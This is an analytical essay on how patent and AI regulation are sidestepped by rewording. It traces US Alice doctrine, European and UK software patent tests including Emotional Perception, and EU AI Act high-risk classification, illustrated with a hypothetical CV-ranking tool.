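The article interprets the longer claims as a success for *Alice* because they are probably narrower. This is reasonable, but the study has no comparison group of technologies that *Alice* did not affect. It also covers only issued patents. If examiners rejected more of the short, broad claims, the average length of issued claims would rise even if drafters wrote as before. Examiners may also have persuaded applicants to add conditions during examination. The extra text in the specifications could be useful technical disclosure, or it could be what the article calls "benefit statements", which help a lawyer argue later that the claim solves a technical problem.

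Drafters could also try to influence which unit examined an application. The patent office assigns applications to units by subject, and allowance rates in the business-method units had dropped sharply. IPWatchdog describes a proposed strategy of emphasising technical features in the title, abstract and first claim so that the application goes to a different unit. It lists "data structures" and "artificial intelligence" among the useful terms. Early data showed more use of "artificial intelligence", but the sample was small, and inventors were probably doing more work on artificial intelligence anyway.

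Patent practitioners discussed this strategy in the comments under the article. One advised colleagues to check the unit number on each filing receipt and to consider redrafting and refiling any application that had gone to a business-method unit. Another wrote that none of their applications had gone to Technology Center 3600 since *Alice*. The strategy did not always work. In a third anecdote, a credit card company's chief patent counsel believed that outside lawyers were avoiding the division, but the company's applications were still going there. These comments are good evidence that some drafters relabelled inventions to get a more lenient examiner. They don't show how many did so, or how often it led to a patent.

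The choice of unit may also have mattered on appeal. Kesan and Wang cite Samuel Hayim and Kate Gaudry's review of 500 decisions by the patent office's appeal board. The board fully upheld the examiner in 80% of business-method cases, compared with 55% to 66% in three computing and communications divisions. But business-method units probably received weaker applications, so the difference does not measure what an applicant would gain by moving the same invention to another unit.

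None of these figures shows whether the inventions improved or only the wording did. Suppose the shop's lawyer redrafts the pricing formula as a way of updating fifty thousand electronic shelf labels, with the computer messaging only those whose price has changed. If the shop's engineers devised this to reduce radio traffic, the shop has a modest technical invention, and competitors may still use the formula in other ways. If every label system already works like this, the lawyer has only added words. In either case, the claim would be longer and might stay out of the business-method units. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to read the old and new claims with an engineer and determine what the applicant had invented and what rights it had given up.

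### Is a test of substance too unpredictable?

Critics of *Alice* argue that the test's resistance to clever drafting does not justify its unpredictability. Judge Kimberly Moore of the Federal Circuit wrote in 2020 that her court was "at a loss as to how to uniformly apply" the law. Her colleague Judge Jay Plager called it an "incoherent body of doctrine". *Assessing 6 Years of Court And USPTO Alice Interpretations* (Kasdan, Quevada and Violago, 2020) mentions a 2019 decision that rejected claims to a garage door opener. The Federal Circuit held that the claims were directed to the abstract idea of "wirelessly communicating status information about a system", although a garage door opener is plainly a machine. Members of Congress have relied on complaints like these in proposing to abolish the exception for abstract ideas, in a 2019 draft and a 2023 bill.

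Jason Reinecke tested the complaint in *Is the Supreme Court's Patentable Subject Matter Test Overly Ambiguous?* (2019) by asking 231 patent attorneys to predict how courts had ruled on software claims from real cases. They were right about two thirds of the time. This is clearly better than chance, but a client deciding whether to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a patent would want better odds. Attorneys might do better in their ordinary work, because claims that reach court are likely to be more doubtful than average.

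Datzov and Rantanen examined the judges instead. They collected all 386 Federal Circuit decisions on patentable subject matter from March 2012 to December 2023. The Federal Circuit found that district courts had reached the wrong result in 14.7% of the cases it reviewed and had made some other error in a further 4.2%. It found that the patent office had reached the wrong result in only 4.5%. This agreement is more impressive because the Federal Circuit does not defer to lower courts on this question. Its own judges dissented on the outcome in 25 of the 386 decisions (6.5%), compared with 7.9% in other patent cases.

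But most of these cases ended the same way. Kasdan and colleagues report that between June 2014 and May 2020, the Federal Circuit found ineligible about 90% of the software patents in appeals from district courts. It also agreed with the patent office's appeal board in all 16 ineligibility appeals they counted from the board. A judge who found every software patent ineligible would have agreed with the Federal Circuit in about 90% of the district court appeals, at least as often as the district courts in Datzov and Rantanen's study did. The two sets of cases cover different periods and kinds of patent, so the comparison is rough. Still, when nearly every litigated patent fails a test, judges can agree very often even if they would disagree about borderline claims.

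The agreement between courts also depends on which cases are appealed, though it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers it. If the parties settle the easy cases, the appeals should be unusually difficult, which makes the agreement more striking. But many appeals will be easy if owners of weak patents keep suing because some defendants will pay to avoid a trial. Datzov and Rantanen discuss these selection effects, and they do not claim that the test is simple or needs no clarification.

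The two studies are compatible because they measure different kinds of predictability. An appeal judge decides after a lower court has ruled and both sides have filed detailed arguments, while an attorney in Reinecke's experiment had to forecast the ruling. The complaint that judges cannot apply *Alice* consistently looks exaggerated, but there is better evidence that drafters often cannot tell whether a doubtful patent claim will survive. As the pricing example showed, earlier law wasn't much more predictable for drafters.

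### How guidance reopened room for drafting

Since 2018, the patent office's instructions to examiners have made the test easier to pass. In *Berkheimer v. HP* (2018), the Federal Circuit held that whether a feature is routine and conventional can be a question of fact. That April, the office told examiners to support such a finding with evidence instead of just asserting it.

The office made a larger change in January 2019, when its revised guidance sorted abstract ideas into three groups: mathematical concepts, mental processes, and certain methods of organising human activity, including commercial practices. The guidance also divided the first step of the *Alice* test in two. Examiners now ask whether a claim recites an idea in one of these groups and, if it does, whether the claim as a whole integrates the idea into a "practical application". If it does, the claim passes and the examiner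 does not need to look for an inventive concept.

Kesan and Wang explain that examiners must give weight to all the additional elements, even conventional ones, when they look for a practical application. Rehnquist took a similar approach in *Diehr*, where he counted the familiar steps of curing rubber in the applicants' favor. But conventional elements contribute little under *Alice*'s second step, so a drafter who adds realistic but familiar detail to an idea has a better chance with an examiner than with a judge.

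Kasdan and colleagues report that about 36% of first office actions in the affected technologies included a subject-matter rejection at the peak in early 2018. Within a few months of the 2019 guidance, the rate fell from 27% or 28% to 17% or 18%, and it then stayed at about 18% to 19%. It had been 19% to 20% in the eighteen months before *Alice*, so the guidance had roughly cancelled the decision's effect on first office actions. Toole and Pairolero estimate that the 2018 memo reduced the probability of rejection by 1.6 percentage points and the 2019 guidance by 11.6.

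Kasdan and colleagues suggest that applicants contributed to the fall by following the new guidance. This can explain little of the immediate drop, because Toole and Pairolero again counted only applications filed before each change. Some of these applicants could have learned to draft better claims from *Alice* or the 2018 memo, and the 2019 estimate, unlike the *Alice* estimate, does not adjust for claim wording. But gradual improvements in drafting would not cause a sudden fall in early 2019. Examiners were probably treating similar claims more leniently, even though the court decisions had not changed.

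The patent office presented the guidance as a remedy for unpredictability. Its press release highlighted Toole and Pairolero's finding that uncertainty had fallen by 44%, which its director, Andrei Iancu, called "remarkable". Uncertainty here is again measured by the variance between examiners' rejection rates. Over roughly the same year, the likelihood of rejection fell by 25%. If every examiner's rejection rate had fallen by a quarter, the variance would have fallen by 44%, because 0.75 squared is 0.56. Greater leniency alone would therefore be expected to produce the 44% fall, even if examiners still disagreed just as much in relative terms.

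Courts do not have to follow the guidance. Christopher Rudy applied for a patent on choosing the colour of a fishing hook according to the clarity of the water. When the office rejected his claim, he argued that it had misapplied its own guidance. In *In re Rudy* (2020), the Federal Circuit upheld the rejection because the guidance "does not carry the force of law". An applicant can therefore get a patent by satisfying an examiner and lose it when a competitor challenges it in court. Until then, the owner can use the patent to seek licence fees or deter rivals, since a court challenge is expensive.

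In 2025 the office gave applicants more room, especially for artificial intelligence. In an August memo to three divisions that examine software and business methods, Deputy Commissioner Charles Kim told examiners not to stretch the "mental processes" group to cover steps that a person cannot practically perform in their head. He also distinguished a claim that recites an abstract idea from one that merely involves it. In the office's examples, a claim to training a neural network in stages on particular sets of images does not recite a mathematical concept, but a claim that names the training algorithms, backpropagation and gradient descent, does. Both networks would involve mathematics when they ran, and the first claim passes this part of the test partly because its drafter did not name the mathematics.

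Kim added that examiners should reject a claim only if it is more likely than not to be ineligible, so uncertainty alone is not a reason for rejection. A drafter who cannot make an ineligible claim eligible may therefore still benefit from making its eligibility uncertain.

The next month, a review panel that included the office's new director, John Squires, decided *Ex parte Desjardins*. Google DeepMind had applied for a patent on training a machine-learning model for a second task without making it worse at the first. The method estimates how important each of the model's parameters is to the first task, then penalises changes to the important ones while the model learns the second. An earlier panel had rejected the claims as a mathematical calculation. Squires's panel reversed that ruling, citing *Enfish* and the specification's explanation that the method preserved earlier knowledge and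 needed less storage. The panel said the ordinary requirements of novelty, inventiveness and clear description were the proper tools for limiting patents. It left in place a separate rejection for obviousness, so the decision did not by itself give DeepMind a patent.

The office made *Desjardins* precedential in November and updated its examination manual accordingly in December. The decision is easy to defend on its facts, because loss of earlier skills is a real technical problem in machine learning and the claim included the steps that addressed it. But the result depended heavily on what the specification said. An applicant with an equally good method might have lost if the specification had described only the equations. Another applicant might win by attributing a vague benefit to a routine calculation. Examiners are supposed to check that the claim reflects the improvement, but they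 do not run the model to test whether it can still perform its first task.

Two memos in December 2025 encouraged applicants to submit evidence of this kind in sworn declarations on patentable subject matter, in which an expert might describe the state of the technology and explain how the invention improves it. Examiners must weigh these declarations with the rest of the record. The declarations are voluntary and cannot add an improvement that a skilled reader would not have found in the original application. If they include test results, they could help examiners tell a real improvement from a well-worded description, since a false sworn statement carries legal risks that a boastful specification does not. But if experts mostly repeat the lawyer's argument in their own name, the declarations will give applicants another chance to redescribe the same claim.

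The Federal Circuit took a stricter view of machine learning in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (April 2025), where it rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and choose programmes for television stations. Recentive argued that its models improved as they trained on new data, but the court answered that all machine learning works this way. It held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough for a patent. DeepMind's claims are different because they change how the model learns. A drafter with an ordinary scheduling tool therefore has an incentive to make it sound more like DeepMind's invention. The studies of rejection rates and drafting cannot show how often that works under the new guidance, because their data end by January 2020.

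## Software patents in Europe and Britain

Article 52(2) of the European Patent Convention, a treaty that Britain and most other European countries have joined, lists things that cannot be patented, including discoveries, mathematical methods, artistic works, presentations of information, methods of doing business and "programs for computers". Article 52(3) excludes these things only "as such", a phrase the treaty doesn't define. On a narrow reading, the exclusion covers a claim to a program alone but not a claim to a computer running it. A broader reading excludes any claim in which the program is the only thing the inventor has added.

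The European Patent Office (EPO) examines applications under the treaty, and its boards of appeal review the examiners' decisions. The boards have long held that an invention must have "technical character" and that the listed items lack it, but they have never defined "technical".

### From the form of the claim to any hardware

In 1998 a board heard an appeal from IBM about a way of recovering a computer system's resources after a failure. The examiners had accepted claims to the method and to the computer system but refused claims to the program that made a computer carry out the method. The board thought this was illogical and held that a program could be patented if running it produced a "further technical effect". Murgitroyd's *Patentability of computer-implemented simulations* explains this as an effect beyond the physical ones expected whenever a program runs. Every program moves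 electric currents around a chip, so those currents alone were not enough. The decision made the form of a claim less important for programs with a technical purpose, but the owner of a program without one could still have a better chance of getting a patent by claiming a machine.

In the Pension Benefit case, decided by a European Patent Office board in 2000, the applicant claimed a method of running a pension scheme and an apparatus programmed to run it. The board refused the method as a way of doing business, even though it used a computer. It accepted that the apparatus was an invention, because a programmed computer is a physical object made for a practical purpose. But it still refused the patent, because the apparatus's only improvement was economic and so did not involve an inventive step, the European term for not being obvious.

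A board ended the distinction between methods and machines in 2004. Hitachi had claimed an online auction in which bidders submitted their prices in advance, so that network delays would not disadvantage anyone. The board held that any method using technical means was an invention, and admitted that this would cover even writing with pen and paper. Another board extended the reasoning to storage media in 2006. After that, a claim in any of the three forms American drafters used could pass the Article 52 test, as long as it mentioned some hardware.

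The board also found that Hitachi's auction method lacked an inventive step. Hitachi had dealt with network delays by changing the rules of the auction, and the board said this avoided the technical problem instead of solving it by technical means.

### The COMVIK method

The boards could afford such an easy hardware test because a 2002 decision, COMVIK, had given them a systematic way to deal with business ideas later. Comvik, a Swedish phone company, had a patent on a SIM card with two subscriber identities. The user could switch between them so that work calls and private calls went on separate bills. An examiner using the COMVIK method today would go through these steps:

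1. Check that the claim includes some technical means.
2. Go through the claim's features and pick out those that contribute to its technical character, meaning that they help to solve a technical problem.
3. Find the closest earlier technology and list what the claim adds to it.
4. State the technical problem that the additions solve. Any non-technical aim goes into the problem as a requirement that a client has given the engineer.
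5. Ask whether the technical solution would have been obvious to an engineer with that requirement.

The fourth step matters most. The board treated Comvik's idea of splitting the bill as an instruction to the engineer, so Comvik could get no credit for it. The remaining task was to store two identities on a card and let the user choose one, which the board considered obvious to someone who knew the mobile phone standards of the time.

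A non-technical feature can still count if it works together with the technical ones. The Arrhenius equation in *Diehr* is mathematics, but it helped determine when to open a press, so it would probably count in Europe.

### A pricing server

Suppose the shop applies for a European patent on a server that runs its markdown formula every night and sends the new prices to electronic shelf labels. Assume other shops already have servers that store prices and update labels, but nobody has used this formula before.

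A claim that includes a server passes the hardware test because a server is hardware. Britain now applies the same test. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026) tells examiners that a single technical feature is enough to pass. The examiner then looks at each feature.

| Feature | Contributes to technical character? | New? |
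|---|---|---|
| Server with memory and processor | Yes | No |
| Sending a price to electronic labels | Yes | No |
| Taking off 5% of the list price for each unsold week | No, it is a commercial rule | Yes |

The formula is the only new feature, and it does not count towards inventive step. The remaining question is whether a programmer, told by the shop's manager to apply the formula, would have found it obvious how to do so on the existing server. It would have been obvious, because it takes a few lines of code, so the claim fails however original or profitable the formula is. Renaming the price a "label control value" would not help, because its role would still be to carry out the manager's pricing policy.

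The result could change if the shop added something technical, such as contacting only the labels whose price has changed. The examiner would have to consider this feature because it reduces radio traffic, though the technique is so common that it may well be obvious. The shop could also reduce traffic by changing its prices only once a month, but that would be a new commercial rule, which would fail for the same reason as Hitachi's auction.

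### Simulations

The EPO's highest body, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, confirmed this approach in decision G 1/19 in 2021. The application concerned a computer simulation of a crowd of pedestrians moving through an environment such as a building. According to the EPO's *Press Communiqué of 10 March 2021 on decision G 1/19*, the examiners had refused the application for lack of inventive step. The board that first heard the appeal doubted that a simulation could have a technical effect without a direct link to physical reality. Herrmann and Hermann report in *G 1/19 released* that the Enlarged Board did not require such a link.

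The Enlarged Board's other answers gave drafters less room. The text reproduced by Just Patent Law (2021) says that basing a simulation on technical principles is not sufficient, so an applicant cannot succeed just by showing that the physics is accurate. Claiming the simulation as part of a design process makes no difference either. Adding "for verifying the design of a railway station" to a claim for a crowd simulation therefore does not help by itself. Carpmaels & Ransford's *G1/19* (2021) notes that the Enlarged Board kept the existing law and chose not to define "technical".

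### Britain's Aerotel test

In 2006, the Court of Appeal departed from the EPO's approach in *Aerotel*, although Britain's Patents Act contains an equivalent exclusion. The court complained that the EPO boards' decisions contradicted one another, and set out its own four-step test. According to a UKIPO decision, the examiner interprets the claim, identifies what it actually contributes, asks whether that contribution falls solely within the excluded matter, and checks that it is technical. Of the two cases before it, the court accepted a system for prepaid telephone calls because it included a new arrangement of equipment. It refused an automated way of preparing the documents to set up a company, which ran on ordinary computers.

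The pricing server would fail at the third step, because the shop has contributed only a way of setting prices. *Aerotel* therefore gave drafters little reason to add familiar hardware to a claim. Stevens's approach in *Flook* had the same effect, as did *Alice* later. An EPO board rejected *Aerotel* a few weeks after the judgment, objecting that the British test mixed up whether something is an invention with whether it is new, which the treaty treats as separate questions. Both offices would have refused the pricing server, but for different legal reasons.

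### Emotional Perception

The disagreement lasted almost twenty years and ended with a case about music recommendations. According to Mondaq's *Emotional Perception*, the company Mashtraxx applied in April 2019 for a patent that later passed to Emotional Perception AI. The invention is meant to recommend a file, such as a song, that produces a similar emotional response to one the user already likes. It uses an artificial neural network, a mathematical model whose numerical settings are adjusted in training until its outputs come close to a target.

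Faegre Drinker's *UK Supreme Court Sets New Standard for AI Patentability* (2026) describes the training as aligning physical properties, such as tempo and tone, with the emotions people perceive. For example, listeners might describe two songs as mournful and a third as cheerful. At first the network has only the songs' physical properties, and it may place the cheerful song next to a mournful one. Training changes the network's settings until songs with similar descriptions are close together. The network can then place a song that nobody has described, and the system can recommend a song near it.

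A UKIPO hearing officer, a senior official who decides disputed applications, refused the application in June 2022 because it claimed a computer program as such. The High Court reversed this in November 2023, and the office responded by telling examiners not to raise the program exclusion against inventions involving neural networks. The Court of Appeal restored the refusal in July 2024. The hearing officer and both courts applied *Aerotel*, so looking for the substance of the invention did not make the result predictable in this case.

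In February 2026, the UK Supreme Court unanimously abandoned *Aerotel* and adopted the EPO's interpretation in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*. It also had to decide whether a neural network is a program. The company argued that "computer" meant a conventional digital computer. The court disagreed because this would exclude analogue and quantum computers, but it also rejected "a machine which processes information" as too broad, since that would include a smoke detector and an old jukebox. It defined a computer as a machine that performs computations, and a program as a set of instructions that any such machine can follow. A network's settings and layout are instructions of this kind, even if a manufacturer has fixed them permanently in a chip.

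This definition is hard to avoid by rebuilding the product, because it depends on what the network does, not what it is made of. But the company no longer needed to avoid it, because its claims mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device. This was enough hardware to show that the claims did not cover a program "as such".

The court called the hardware test a "very low hurdle" and said that an "intermediate step" must follow, in which the examiner filters out features that don't contribute to the technical character of the invention as a whole. Whether a feature is technical in itself doesn't matter, so hardware can be filtered out and mathematics can stay in. British examiners may still use their usual method for inventive step, known as *Pozzoli*, in which they identify the inventive concept, compare it with earlier technology and decide whether the differences were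 obvious. The UKIPO had warned that combining this method with the European filter would create a "Frankenstein monster", according to the patent blog Tufty the Cat's *A Supreme Court Fudge* (2026).

The justices did not apply the filter to the music system, because nobody had argued the point in detail, and they sent the application back to the hearing officer. A UKIPO examiner concluded in May 2026 that the claims lacked an inventive step, as GJE's *Emotional Perception* reports. On 1 October the office refused the application on that ground, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit regarding the patentability of AI*. The application had been filed more than seven years earlier and had now failed both the old test and the new one. The company's counsel accused the office of "archaic thinking" in World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’*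 (2026), while the hearing officer maintained that he had followed the Supreme Court.

The blog Tufty the Cat had predicted this in February, reasoning that a recommendation was only information for a person to think about, so the network would have to make the computer work better in some way. A reader replied that the training method was itself the central invention and did interact with the technical parts of the system. Both accepted that the claim passed the hardware test.

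### Where the rewording goes next

A definition that anyone can satisfy by adding a few words does less harm if a later test ignores those words. The pricing server's owner can pass the hardware test by mentioning a server, but the later examination gives no credit for it. This safeguard works only if the later test discounts the same things that the first was meant to keep out. American law in 1999 also had an easy subject-matter test followed by a test for obviousness, but the second test took business features into account. A shop with a truly new pricing formula could therefore have got an American patent and been refused a European one.

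The arrangement also depends on somebody applying the later test every time. A patent office does this before it grants a patent, but two-stage tests in AI law may not guarantee it. Applying that test takes work. Under *Aerotel*, British examiners sometimes refused to search for earlier technology because they could reject the application without a search. The new guidance tells them to search for the features that contribute to technical character, so an application that once failed quickly may now need a fuller examination.

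Several patent lawyers think the British change has mostly moved the uncertainty. Berry and Nathani, in *Emotional Perception AI*, expect the main disputes to shift to the intermediate step. Carpmaels & Ransford's *UK IPO’s new software patent guidance* (2026) warns that the practical effect may be limited, since so much depends on which features the examiner treats as technical. Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course for computer implemented inventions* (2026) describes an early case that supports them. An examiner applying the new test to an application by FLIR Belgium filtered out most of the claim as presentations of information, and a hearing officer then filtered the same claim very differently.

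Wording can matter at this stage too, because someone has to state the technical problem. Marks & Clerk's *Emotional Perception and the limits of technical character at the UKIPO* considers two descriptions of what the music system does. A hearing officer might call the problem subjective if it is described as closing the "semantic gap" between a file's measurable properties and what people perceive in it. A description of the same network that refers only to the physical properties used to make a prediction sounds more technical. The firm concludes that the question "quickly becomes circular". Drafters have already begun to adapt. Reddie & Grose's *Drafting Strategies for UKIPO and EPO Computer-Implemented Inventions After Emotional Perception* (2026) appeared three days after the new guidance, and D Young & Co advise applicants to show in both the claims and the specification how each distinguishing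 feature contributes to technical character.

The critics are right about inventions like the music recommender, where a drafter can name a plausible technical problem and reasonable people disagree about whether it is the real one. Their objection is much weaker for the pricing server. Its drafter can easily add hardware to the claim, but would then have to name a technical problem that the formula solves, and an examiner can check the answer against what ordinary shop servers already do.

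## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

A European patent examiner applies an easy test for hardware, then a harder one that ignores hardware added only for appearance. The EU AI Act also sets a series of tests, but the provider applies them to its own product. It decides whether the product is an AI system, whether its intended purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and whether an exemption applies. If any of these answers is in the provider's favour, the provider has none of the high-risk duties unless an authority disagrees.

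Take again the hiring program that puts four hundred applications in order, and suppose it gives each applicant a score:

score = 5 × years of relevant experience (up to ten) + 20 for a required licence + 30 × similarity

A trained language model compares each CV with the job advertisement and produces a similarity score from 0 to 1. Ana has six years' experience, the licence and a similarity of 0.4, so she scores 30 + 20 + 12 = 62. Ben has four years' experience, the licence and a similarity of 0.9, so he scores 20 + 20 + 27 = 67 and ranks above her. The vendor could describe this program as a ranking system, a preparatory sorting aid, rule-based software or one use of a general-purpose assistant.

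### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (reprinted with the latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. Inference separates AI from ordinary software. Recital 12, one of the explanatory statements at the start of the Act, excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

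The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on this definition exclude basic data processing, classical heuristics, simple predictions such as an average, and some kinds of mathematical optimisation. Under the guidelines, a program can be autonomous even if a person supplies its input, as long as nobody specifies the output exactly. Confusingly, they list linear and logistic regression among the methods outside the definition, even though a logistic regression fitted to past hiring decisions learns its weights from data. A vendor whose tool uses such a model could at least argue that the Act does not apply.

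### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are safety components of products needing third-party checks, such as lifts and toys, or that are such products themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or other non-safety functions does not qualify.

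The amended Act limits what a provider can achieve with this wording, because a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A lift manufacturer could call its door-closing software a convenience feature, but the software would still be a safety component if a malfunction could injure a passenger. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the list of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by August 2028.

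Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its purpose is on the list in Annex III. The list covers particular uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can add uses within its eight areas if they are at least as risky as the existing ones. It cannot add a ninth area by itself. The entry on recruitment covers systems for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

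Whether a use is on the list can depend on who controls the tool. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the recruitment entry does not cover a tool that jobseekers use to rank vacancies for themselves, because it operates outside the employer's selection process. The entry does cover an employment agency's system that ranks candidates or suggests vacancies to jobseekers. The calculations could be almost identical, but the agency's ranking can determine which candidates an employer hears about.

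### The provider's statement of purpose

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider must decide the purpose before it sells the system or puts it into service, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. If the stated purpose does not include a use listed in Annex III, the system cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2), whatever it could do in practice.

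This gives the provider considerable but not complete control, because the definition covers its sales material as well as its contract. In the draft, the European Commission therefore says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. It also says that a provider that presents its system as suitable for a wide range of tasks, without consistently excluding high-risk ones, will be treated as intending those too, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

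DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The law firm points out that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public administration, and may not be able to disclaim these uses in their terms of service.

The presumption is easier to justify when a vendor advertises an assistant for "every task in your office", which can reasonably be read to include ranking job applicants. But if a vendor says little about uses, the Commission is inferring a purpose from what the system can do. Such a vendor could argue that the Commission has merged intended purpose with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines separately as use outside the intended purpose. The guidelines will not bind anyone even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

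### The four exemptions

A system with a purpose listed in Annex III can avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that the system meets one of four conditions. The Commission's draft gives examples of the limits of each condition.

| Permitted task | Example that may qualify | Example that goes too far |
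|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed assessment | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in earlier decisions | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing an outcome in a live case |
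| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending what to decide in a particular case |

The Commission wants authorities to interpret these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also says that no assessment of risk applies beyond the four conditions. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read Article 6(3) more loosely, as letting companies declassify a system that they judge to pose no significant risk. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies make a system's risk look low by manipulating its measurable features or by choosing a favourable method of calculation. Under the Commission's reading, a provider could not rely on its own calculation that harm is improbable. It would have to fit its system into one of the four kinds of task,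 which gives it a reason to choose words like "sort", "flag" and "prepare".

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for an exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or health. Listing people by age or height does not necessarily count, but predicting how well they would do a job does. The rule can also apply to profiling of people other than applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to look for inconsistencies in its hiring decisions. The system might qualify for an exemption, but not if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

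The wording of the profiling rule makes it harder to avoid. The four conditions concern what a system is "intended to" do, while the profiling rule applies if the system "performs" profiling. An inspector could therefore run the hiring program, see that it scores people's suitability and reject the exemption without interpreting the brochure. The Commission's draft weakens this difference a little by telling providers to ask whether the system "is intended to be used" to evaluate people. There is some basis for this, because profiling is itself defined by the aim of the processing, but there is little doubt about that aim when a tool's only output is a suitability score.

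### Who decides, and who can overrule the provider

The provider initially decides whether an exemption applies. If it claims one, it must document its reasoning before it sells the system. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the intended purpose, explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, identify the condition that applies and explain why the system does not profile people. The provider does not have to submit the document for approval, but an authority can ask for it at any time.

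The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this duty. Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form after the EU's two data protection bodies objected, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Under the Omnibus, providers no longer have to include in the registration form a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or a list of the countries where the system is available. A rival company or a campaign group can still look up which condition a provider relies on, but not the provider's reasons.

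National market surveillance authorities can evaluate a system, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and require corrective action. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to circumvent those rules. The Commission's AI Office usually has exclusive power to supervise an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

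A provider that accepts that Annex III covers its system but claims an exemption has duties to document and register, which it can avoid by arguing instead that the system's purpose is not on the list. Claiming the exemption also requires the provider to explain in writing why its system would otherwise be high-risk, and an authority could later use that explanation against it. A cautious lawyer may therefore prefer to define the purpose so narrowly that no exemption is needed, which also leaves no database entry for anyone to check.

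### The CV tool under four descriptions

Describing the program as a "ranking system" makes it high-risk. The Commission's draft describes a very similar tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores or a list of the "top 5 candidates". The Commission considers that tool high-risk because the scores are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though recruiters can override its recommendations. The vendor could not claim an exemption either, because the program profiles applicants.

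The vendor cannot bring the program under the exemption for preparatory tasks by calling it a "preparatory sorting aid", because the program ranks people by suitability. The Commission treats a tool as evaluating candidates if it prioritises some applications, even if a person makes the final choice. It accepts that a system may be preparatory if it converts file formats or puts degrees into standard categories without giving them any weight, but this program places Ben above Ana entirely because of weights.

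The exemption becomes harder to apply if the vendor makes a small change, removing the scores and letting recruiters search the CVs instead. A recruiter asks for a licence and at least five years' experience, and the program shows Ana but not Ben. The draft exempts a system that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search, but it classes a sourcing tool as high-risk if the tool takes criteria such as years of experience from a recruiter, finds matching profiles and generates a shortlist. A list of search results can be a shortlist, so the vendor would prefer to describe the program as a search. The Commission could clarify the boundary by asking whether the system itself judges how well a person matches or only retrieves facts the recruiter asked for.

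The program would fall outside the Act as "rule-based software" if people had written all its rules. The vendor could truthfully say that people chose the formula and its weights, but the similarity figure comes from a trained model and changes the result. Without it, Ana would have 50 points and Ben 40. The Commission says that authorities should assess split architectures as a whole, and that an exemption for one module does not exempt the combined system if that system influences decisions about individuals. Putting ordinary software around the model therefore does not remove the model from the Act.

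The vendor could replace the model with a count of keywords chosen by the employer. The program would then follow only rules written by people and would probably fall outside the Act, though it could still reject good applicants for using the wrong words. This redesign is hard to call avoision, because it is a real technical change and legislators deliberately excluded such software. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

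A vendor could also sell only an AI component that extracts facts from CVs and let the employer write the scoring formula. The Commission would exempt the component if it is "genuinely separable" and does not feed outputs that materially influence individual cases. A vendor that supplies a suggested formula with the extractor, or advertises it for scoring, would have trouble qualifying. If the employer builds the scoring system alone, the vendor has a better case, but the employer may take on the provider's duties.

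The vendor could also present the program as one function of a general-purpose assistant. This fails if the vendor advertises the assistant to recruiters or presents it as suitable for all office work. It can succeed if every document excludes hiring and other high-risk uses. The draft requires the vendor to describe the assistant's limits clearly, but does not explicitly require the assistant to refuse to rank CVs. A vendor could therefore keep the capability and change only the documents. It would have to give up advertising to recruiters, much as a patent applicant gives up some rights by narrowing a claim.

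### When the customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. The third condition would apply to an employer that builds a CV-ranking service on an assistant whose vendor excluded hiring from its stated purpose.

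The case is less clear when a recruiter pastes twenty CVs into the assistant and asks for the best five. The recruiter has used the assistant for a high-risk purpose, but it is debatable whether one request changes the system's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may clarify this.

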